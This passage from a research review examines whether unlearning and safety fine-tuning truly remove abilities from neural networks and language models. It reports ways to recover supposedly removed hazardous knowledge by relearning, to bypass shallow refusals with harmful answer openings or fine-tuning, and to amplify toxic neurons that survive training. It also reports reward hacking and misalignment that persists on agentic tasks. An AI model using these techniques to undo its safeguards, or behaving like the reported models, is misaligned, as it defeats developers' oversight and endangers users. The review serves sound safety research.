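They then ran the unlearning methods on the head alone. The random-label method reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 0.0%, whether it trained the head or the whole network. Accuracy on the other classes was 93.4% with the head alone and 92.9% with the whole network. Most of the other methods gave similar results. The clearest failure was SVD on three classes at once, which left accuracy on those classes at 68.5% with the head alone and 57.4% with the whole network. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retained classes left accuracy on the forgotten class at 47.7% when it changed every layer, but 0.0% when it changed only the head.

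As with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, the encoder is unchanged, and output accuracy can't distinguish the resulting model from one that has lost the class. This matters more in unlearning, because the encoder is still shaped by images of the class the network should have forgotten.

Changing more layers doesn't guarantee a different result. Habbati and colleagues found that about 92% of the squared gradient for forgetting a CIFAR-10 class fell in the final layers. This probably explains why selecting weights with SalUn left the class as recoverable as selecting them at random or not restricting them at all. When they froze the final layers to force the changes into earlier ones, the network could still forget the class at the output, but the class remained linearly separable in the representation. Gao and colleagues' remedy instead keeps the head's weights tied to the class averages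 during unlearning.

### When the probe and the relearning test disagree

Yong and colleagues ran a probe and their relearning test on ResNet-18 networks that had forgotten the aeroplane class of CIFAR-10. The probe was again a new linear head, and the relearning test used only five aeroplane pictures.

| Model | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
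|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.9–57.7% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.1–82.6% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.8–78.0% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

A probe gives similar results for SCRUB and retrained models, yet SCRUB models recover the class about ten times as fast as retrained ones. After Amnesiac, which trains on wrong labels, a probe can easily read the class, but none of the three runs recovered it within the allowed number of passes.

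SCRUB's fast recovery is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because accuracy on all the other classes fell to zero. A network that labels every picture an aeroplane would get the same result without being able to recognise one. The probe result is also incomplete, because SCRUB's representations of aeroplanes differed from the retrained models' more than the retrained models' differed from each other. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, SCRUB scored 0.517 against the retrained models, which scored 0.800 against each other. SCRUB also failed at the output in harder settings. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, the model still recognised 67.8% of the images it should have forgotten.

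Amnesiac's result makes more sense given the data and the head that each test uses. The probe trains a new head on the full training set, which includes 5,000 labelled aeroplanes. The relearning test uses only five aeroplanes and starts from a head that has learned to give other answers. Information that a probe can read easily with many labels can therefore still be hard to bring back with a few.

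The best evidence of leftover information comes from SSD, which weakens the parameters most important to the forgotten class, and POUR-D, which works on the representation directly. Their models were more readable than the retrained models, recovered sooner, and kept much higher accuracy on the other classes. But this evidence comes from only five successful runs, and one POUR-D run did not recover.

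### Why the two retrained baselines differ

Gao and colleagues report a probe score of 77.4% for the retrained model, while Yong and colleagues report 45.1%, although both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed one class. Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes, and Yong and colleagues removed only aeroplanes in this test. The choice of class probably explains little of the 32-point gap, since the standard deviation across Gao and colleagues' ten classes was 4.6 points.

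The training also differed. Yong and colleagues trained the new head for only ten passes at a low learning rate. This is a more likely explanation than their use of a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, which should make an unseen class easier to read. A head can quickly pick out a class whose images already sit close together, but may need longer if the encoder never learned to group them. The probe's 98.2% accuracy on the original model is unusually high for test images, so they may also have scored it on training images. Neither the short training nor the choice of scoring images has been tested directly as an explanation.

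The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Amnesiac's probe score of 74.7% is almost 30 points above the 45.1% of Yong and colleagues' retrained model, but it would suggest complete forgetting if compared with the 77.4% of Gao and colleagues' retrained model. SCRUB scores close to the retrained model in both studies, with 74.8% against 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' and 46.0% against 45.1% in Yong and colleagues'. Probe scores are therefore much more informative when the reference model has had the same training and the same probe.

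### Testing a language model on facts the attacker never supplies

When a language model has learned facts in a short fine-tuning stage, researchers can build a reference model by repeating that stage without those facts. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examines such a reference model on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. The model still answered a considerable share of the questions about the omitted facts correctly, possibly because the retained and omitted examples were so similar.

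Repeating pretraining is far too expensive, so Deeb and Roger define removal without a reference model. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and the training data said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the answer. The mutual information I measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

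Their attack with independent facts is a way to estimate this:

1. Split the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Make the model unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

If unlearning has only taught the model to avoid the right answers, training on T can undo that avoidance for V too, without teaching the model any of the answers in V. In an ordinary relearning test, by contrast, it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from teaching the facts again. Probes can miss facts that are stored in the weights but not readable from the activations. They score poorly on models treated with RMU, a method that disrupts the activations for harmful prompts, yet carefully designed prompts can still draw out the information.

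The recovery rate is

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after training on T.

Deeb and Roger mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts included the years of historical events and answers to questions about hazardous subjects. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten, and one that trains on wrong answers. They allowed each to lower performance on other tasks by at most 5%. The 88% recovery for pretrained information was the minimum across the three methods. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other tasks to 25%.

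Two controls make these results convincing. Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays and trained a model on T without ever teaching it V. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test itself teaches the model little about V. For the opposite control, they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the weights. Unlearning brought accuracy down to 35%, and training on other birthdays brought it back up to 83%.

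For birthdays learned in ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the methods, though it was still high for RMU. Correct guesses count towards the recovery rate, so a model that never learned the facts would still have a rate of about 31% if the original model answers nearly every question correctly. Those two methods may therefore have removed nearly all of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easier to reverse. They warn that tests on recently taught facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained knowledge.

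A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the information was still there, but a low one doesn't prove it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to split into independent pieces.

### Later results with the same test

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses the same design but measures recovery as the accuracy after retraining minus the accuracy after unlearning. This difference can mislead, because a method that changes nothing would score close to zero, and one that pushes accuracy below chance gets a larger difference when accuracy merely returns to chance. Checking the accuracy after retraining as well is safer.

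Those figures come from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The forgotten questions are about cyberattacks, and the last column shows accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After training on other facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
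| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of layers thought to store facts, and two additions, CIR and MCU, are meant to make that change harder to reverse. Assuming guessing gives 25%, the model treated with RMU regained about 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The model treated with MLP Breaking and both additions regained about 20%, with little loss of general knowledge.

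Xiao and colleagues explain the usual fragility by looking at where the representations change. Most of the variation in a model's representations lies along a few dominant directions, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Retraining on other facts often reversed more than 90% of the change in these directions. Their simplified theory puts the share reversed in direction k after t steps at about

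1 − exp(−cσₖ²t),

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction and c is a positive constant. Changes in directions with little variance therefore last longer.

The formula predicts slower recovery in those directions, but the share reversed still approaches 1 if training continues. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that an attacker could not reliably rebuild the changes in those directions even with unlimited steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the best method removed the information or made it harder to recover.

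### Hidden knowledge or a broken model?

Unlearning can also make a language model perform poorly on everything. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, therefore ask both whether forgetting is reversible and whether it harms retained knowledge. They made Yi, a 6-billion-parameter model, unlearn 100 sets of text one after another by raising its loss on them, then fine-tuned it on the forgotten text.

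| Learning rate during unlearning | Text | Before | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | Forgotten | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.000005 | Retained | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | Forgotten | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.00003 | Retained | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Relearning used the forgotten text itself, so the 80.0% in the first row could reflect new learning as well as hidden knowledge. The recovery on retained text is more informative because that text wasn't in the relearning data. It suggests that unlearning had disrupted the model's general ability to use what it had learned. The higher learning rate made the loss permanent but also ruined the model.

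Accuracy after unlearning was very low in both cases, so it was a poor indicator of which model would recover. The distance the representations had moved from their original positions was a better one. They had moved about 12 units at the lower learning rate and 133 at the higher one.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives another reason to check general performance. After retraining, a damaged version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, gained 16.5 points on the questions it was supposed to have forgotten. Its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the retraining had partly repaired the model and the gain was not specific to the targeted knowledge.

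Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like lasting, selective forgetting. They used a method that changes only the most influential weights, which cut Yi's accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 37.8%. Retraining on retained text raised it only to 46.9%. In a similar experiment, retraining on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. The forgetting was not perfectly selective, since accuracy on retained text was still 7 to 12 points below the original after retraining. Neither experiment retrained the model on any of the forgotten text, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in the main experiments. A stronger attack might therefore have recovered more.

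## Does safety fine-tuning change a language model or only the start of its answers?

Unlike unlearning, safety fine-tuning aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, which it can do without losing the knowledge needed to answer them. In several open models, this training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. If an answer begins without a refusal, the model often continues much as it would have before safety training. Developers can train a model so that the change extends further into the answer, but even then the model may behave well only in settings that resemble its safety training.

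### Early in the answer, not late in the network

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through all its layers and gives every possible next token a probability. "Shallow" safety training changes these probabilities mostly for the first few tokens of the answer. "Shallow" here refers to position in the answer, and the weights that changed may be in any layer.

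The comparison with last-layer retraining holds in one respect. A new head stops a bird classifier from using the background but leaves the background readable. Shallow safety training stops a model from starting a harmful answer but leaves it able to finish one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give an extreme example. The probability of a harmful answer is

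P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

If training sets the first factor to zero, the model never writes this answer, even if the second factor is still 1.

The comparison fails in two other ways. Last-layer retraining leaves the encoder unchanged, whereas a change in the first few tokens does not show which layers stayed the same. What remains after safety training also matters more, because a tendency to continue harmful answers is what the training is meant to prevent, while a bird classifier's ability to detect water is harmless by itself.

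### Measuring the change at each token

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained ("aligned") models with the base models they came from. They measured the difference at token k by the KL divergence,

Dₖ = Σ P_aligned(v) · log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and both models have read the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. Dₖ is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The researchers used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, in versions with about 7 billion parameters, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

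Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and an aligned model does so 99% of the time, but both continue any given opening in the same way. Treating the opening as one token with two possible values, we get

D₁ = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.1) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.9) ≈ 2.22,

and zero at every later token. The aligned model looks far safer, although training changed only its first step.

The aligned Llama 2 model began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then took base models without safety training and started their answers with such openings. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the opening, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Base models have presumably learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve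 most of its effect by making a refusal the likely opening. Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut, and it fits the usual definition because the rule works on ordinary requests, where the model writes its own opening, but fails when the answer has already started differently.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar but less extreme pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. They also listed the tokens that the base model still preferred more strongly than the aligned one. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, so some of the divergence probably reflects changes in style rather than safety.

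### Training on recoveries and protecting the first tokens

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train the aligned Llama 2 model to recover from a bad start. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight away. The rest of the time, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. These combined texts are incoherent, so people writing example answers would be unlikely to produce them. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests, to preserve its other abilities.

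The table shows how often the model went on to give a harmful answer after a harmful opening.

| Length of harmful opening | Original aligned model | After training on recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. The model's answers became only slightly worse, beating those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. However, all the openings in this test were of lengths used in training.

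The second remedy protects the early tokens when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Small amounts of further training can weaken a model's refusals, and Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe this fragility as common. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first tokens most. They therefore multiplied the usual training signal at token t by a weight,

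wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), with Δₜ = log P_aligned(yₜ) − log P_new(yₜ),

where yₜ is the token in the training example and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At first the new model equals the aligned one, so Δₜ is 0 and the weight is 1. As training makes yₜ more likely, Δₜ becomes negative and the weight shrinks.

The constant βₜ sets how quickly a token's weight falls as training makes the token more likely. The researchers chose 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token about 7.4 times as likely (Δₜ = −2), its weight is 0.04 if βₜ is 2 and 0.90 if βₜ is 0.1. The model can therefore learn the body of the new answers while its openings stay close to the original ones.

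They tested this on three harmless tasks. Before fine-tuning, the aligned Llama 2 model answered 1.5% of the harmful requests harmfully.

| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary → constrained | Task score, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |

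Gemma had less need of protection, since ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks raised its rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

Both remedies support the same diagnosis. Training on recoveries extends safe behaviour to later tokens. The constraint preserves the existing refusals but doesn't extend them to later tokens, and it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning applies it.

### Why training changes so little after the first few tokens

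Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by what the base model can already do. Suppose training shows the model a complete refusal. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The pull on that token's score, before the scores become probabilities, is

1 − p.

If the base model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 5%, the pull is 0.95. Once the refusal has started, the base model may give the next word a probability of 99%, and the pull is only 0.01. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to change how it continues.

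They prove a version of this for ordinary fine-tuning and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions for those tokens is at most a constant times √(2ε). After a limited number of small training steps, the later predictions stay close to the base model's.

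The proof makes a stronger assumption than the measurements support. In Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that probability the pull is also 0.5, weaker than at an unexpected opening but far from zero. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a softer version of their assumption, and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible. So their account is better at explaining why training concentrates on the opening than why later tokens would hardly change.

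*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) offers a different explanation, which applies to training that penalises harm in the answer as a whole. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal at token t is the covariance between hₜ and the direction the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. If every possible token at position t leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, so there is no training signal at that position.

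In the example with two openings, a refusal always leads to a harmless answer. Suppose that any other opening always leads to a harmful one. The base model refuses 10% of the time, so the variance in harm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The opening accounts for all of it, so later tokens produce no training signal. Because the training objective also penalises differences from the base model, the best solution leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged. More data or longer training with the same objective would not change this.

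Young's remedy is an extra penalty for failing to turn back after a harmful opening, which closely resembles training on recoveries. In the idealised theory, a penalty of strength β changes the probability of turning back from p₀ to p, where

log[p/(1 − p)] = log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + β.

If the base model turns back 1% of the time, β = 3 raises this to about 17% and β = 7 to about 92%. This result is purely theoretical. It assumes that harm is known exactly and that training can freely adjust the predictions at each position, which isn't possible in a real network with shared weights.

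### Divergence at later tokens is not proof of deep change

Shared weights also complicate the measurement, because training that changes the opening of an answer can alter later predictions as a side effect. Young shows that such side effects can raise the divergence at later tokens without making the model more likely to abandon a harmful answer it has begun. A better test of depth is to start the answer with harmful text and measure how often the model recovers, as Qi and colleagues did.

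Even good recovery from a harmful opening does not show that the model has changed. Bach and colleagues ran the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 side by side. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that were more likely under the base model than under the aligned one, in proportion to the difference. The rate of harmful answers after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at the start of the answer and was still about 6 later. Both measures look like the result of deep safety training, yet the aligned model's weights were unchanged.

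Two recent training methods change more than the opening words of an answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts but low divergence on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, and trains the model to write an assessment and a decision before it responds. The divergence is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This fits Young's account, because the tokens that determine whether the answer will be harmful now include the assessment and not just the first words of a refusal. The divergence alone can't show how well either kind of model would recover from a bad start.

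### Toxic components that stay in the network

Researchers have also looked for the change inside models. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2, an older model with 24 layers, less toxic. Part of each layer adds up the contributions of many neurons,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,

where vᵢ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely and mᵢ is how active the neuron is. The activity depends on how well the current representation x matches another fixed vector, kᵢ. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text and found the vectors vᵢ that pointed most nearly in its direction. Many of them promoted insults or obscenities.

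They then trained GPT-2 on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors had barely changed, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the representation so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When the researchers multiplied the vectors kᵢ of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

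For example, suppose x · k is 0.5 before DPO, and small changes in nine earlier layers then each reduce it by 0.05. This leaves x · k at 0.05, so the neuron contributes little, although the toxic vector v is unchanged. Multiplying k by ten brings x · k back to 0.5.

This experiment shows that the toxic vectors can still affect the output. But it doesn't include a comparison with a model that never learned from toxic text, so it doesn't show how much toxicity the same amplification would produce in such a model.

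In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from the toxic neurons. In four original models, they set the activity of chosen neurons to its average level after DPO and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
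|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons account for only about 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts in activity across the whole network. Neurons that promote toxic text become less active, and those that suppress it become more active. The four groups in the last column contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity. They leave out the roughly half whose changes increased it, which may be why the results in that column are sometimes better than DPO's.

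Yang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons. But the toxic vectors were again almost identical before and after training, so their results don't show that DPO erases them. DPO still changes how strongly the model uses components it already had, but the change is spread so widely that it is hard to locate.

### A thin wrapper over an old ability

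Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found a much more concentrated change. They trained a small language model to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, it almost always practised on the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The model could solve the new task with its old ability:

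number of b = number of a + 1.

This is a shortcut, and the model failed on strings that broke the pattern. Jain and colleagues call the small added step a wrapper around the old ability, and they tested for it in three ways.

- **Pruning.** They searched for neurons whose removal would help the model to count a again. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough, and the model got worse at the new task. It is unlikely that removing so few neurons could have created an ability to count.
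- **Probing.** A linear probe could usually still read the number of a's from the model's internal representations. It did less well after fine-tuning with a larger learning rate.
- **Retraining.** They trained the model to count a again. It was perfect after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 and a larger learning rate. When b had been common in the original training, the old ability returned in 100 to 1,000 steps.

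The researchers then studied models that write simple English stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists and compared them with a model whose original training data contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during retraining for the fine-tuning method that reduced twists most, at two learning rates.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
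|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid twists, larger rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to avoid twists, smaller rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models start at the same level, so the faster return is good evidence that fine-tuning left some of the old ability in place. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories. The other two fine-tuning methods are less informative because 31% to 69% of their stories still had twists before retraining began.

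Jain and colleagues often found the wrapper in the later half of the network, a pattern closer to last-layer retraining than anything seen in GPT-2 after DPO. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises moving away from the original model. The penalty may favour many tiny changes over a few large ones. If so, whether a change stays near the output depends partly on the training objective.

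Neither result shows that all safety training works the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, accepts that some refusal behaviour in particular models depends on a few identifiable components, but cautions that this does not make safety as a whole a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

### Safe in chat but not on other tasks

Safety training can also cover only a narrow range of situations. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models learned a shortcut called reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward without doing the task as intended. These models also became misaligned in other ways, and developers then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some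 tests of agentic tasks, where the model acts and doesn't just converse.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let t be 0 in a chat and 1 in an agentic task, and suppose the model misbehaves when

u + vt

is positive. If reward hacking leaves u = 2 and v = 1, it misbehaves in both settings. Safety training on chats can lower u to −0.5, which makes the score negative there. But on an agentic task the score is still 0.5. Training on chats, where t is 0, leaves v unchanged, just as clean pictures left the background's weight unchanged in the two-number model.

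Dubiński and colleagues found similar results for emergent misalignment, which training on insecure code can cause. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight test questions. When a system prompt asked it to answer in a code template, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400 if the figure covers all three training runs. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the difference probably comes from the training on insecure code. But the safety training had removed nearly all of the problem even with the template.

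Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round of training made the effect much larger. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time with the code template. GPT-4.1's rate with the template was 31.2%. Some misalignment appeared with the template even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code.

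The mixture itself may teach the model to behave differently in different settings. All the bad examples involve code and all the good ones are conversations, so the format of a request predicts how the model should behave. In a second experiment, the researchers used data with a more uniform format. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when the researchers reworded three of them to mention fishing, seafood or the sea, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The topic had become a spurious feature that also affected answers to questions that weren't about recipes.

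A third repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour seem appropriate, in the hope that the model will learn to behave badly only when instructed to. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. When they then gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With the self-written examples, milder or opposite instructions no longer caused any misalignment. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1%.

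These differences may help explain why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's study, where it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout, and the tests did not repeat the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so they could not test this explanation directly.

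## Which fixes make the removed behaviour hard to bring back?

The repairs that are hardest to undo come close to training a new model. Developers can train a new network on a repaired model's outputs, or leave the unwanted material out of pretraining. Other methods need less compute, such as changing the features during unlearning or protecting refusals during later fine-tuning, but there is less evidence that they work. Most of this research deals with facts, skills and refusals, and little of it applies directly to shortcuts, because a shortcut's cue is a normal part of the input.

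### Tying the head to the features

Gao and colleagues designed class-mean-feature unlearning to stop a network from hiding a class by changing only its head. The method always calculates the head from the features:

1. Run the images through the encoder and average the representations of each class.
2. Subtract the mean of these averages from each one, scale the results to length 1, and use them as the head's weights.
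3. Keep this head fixed while an existing unlearning method trains the encoder for one pass through the data.
4. Recalculate the head and repeat.

Training therefore has to move the representations of the forgotten images, for example by mixing them with those of other classes. This adds little computation, about one run of the data through the encoder per pass.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with the head tied in this way and one class to forget. For comparison, the retrained model scores 0.0% on the forgotten class with its own head, 77.4% with a new head, and 94.7% on the other classes.

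| Method | Forgotten class, own head: ordinary → tied | Forgotten class, new head: ordinary → tied | Other classes: ordinary → tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label | 0.0% → 80.7% | 92.5% → 85.7% | 92.9% → 94.3% |
| SalUn | 0.0% → 78.1% | 92.6% → 84.7% | 93.2% → 94.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% → 54.5% | 67.1% → 68.0% | 92.9% → 91.9% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% → 33.8% | 74.8% → 60.7% | 91.4% → 92.5% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% → 12.9% | 85.3% → 31.2% | 91.8% → 91.8% |

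Only UNSIR comes close to making the network forget the class. With random labels or SalUn, the network still recognises about four in five of the images it should have forgotten. The CIFAR-10 results for these two methods contradict Gao and colleagues' claim that tied heads consistently make the class less readable than retraining does.

UNSIR's 31.2% is far below the retrained model's 77.4%. That is a success if the goal is to make the class unreadable, but over-erasure if the goal is to match the retrained model, and the unusually low score could itself reveal which class the developer removed. The UNSIR network also still predicts the class correctly about one time in eight, while the retrained model never does. Gao and colleagues measured recovery only with classifiers on frozen features, so their results don't show how quickly further training would bring the class back.

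### Training a new network on the outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to give the desired outputs makes the removed behaviour hard to bring back. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

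A third network started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The researchers found the same pattern with models that had or hadn't learned multiplication and division. All three networks behaved alike before the test, so the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained.

Distillation means training one network to copy another's outputs. In practice there is no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning and then distil the suppressed model into a fresh network. The new network learns only from the suppressed model's outputs and has no access to its weights. In some tests, it relearned the ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

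The result depends on how well the first step works. In the arithmetic test, the teacher treated with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and 6.8% on the problems it should have forgotten. A teacher treated with a method that makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible had 80% and 1.3%, and distilling from it gave a more robust student.

A fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried resetting the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

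(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is the suppressed model, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more distillation. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing and with labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

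The evidence is weaker for a larger pretrained model. On Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

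Developers can also filter the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text without documents about hazardous biology. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier can then choose which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version removes them all, about 8% of the pretraining set. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

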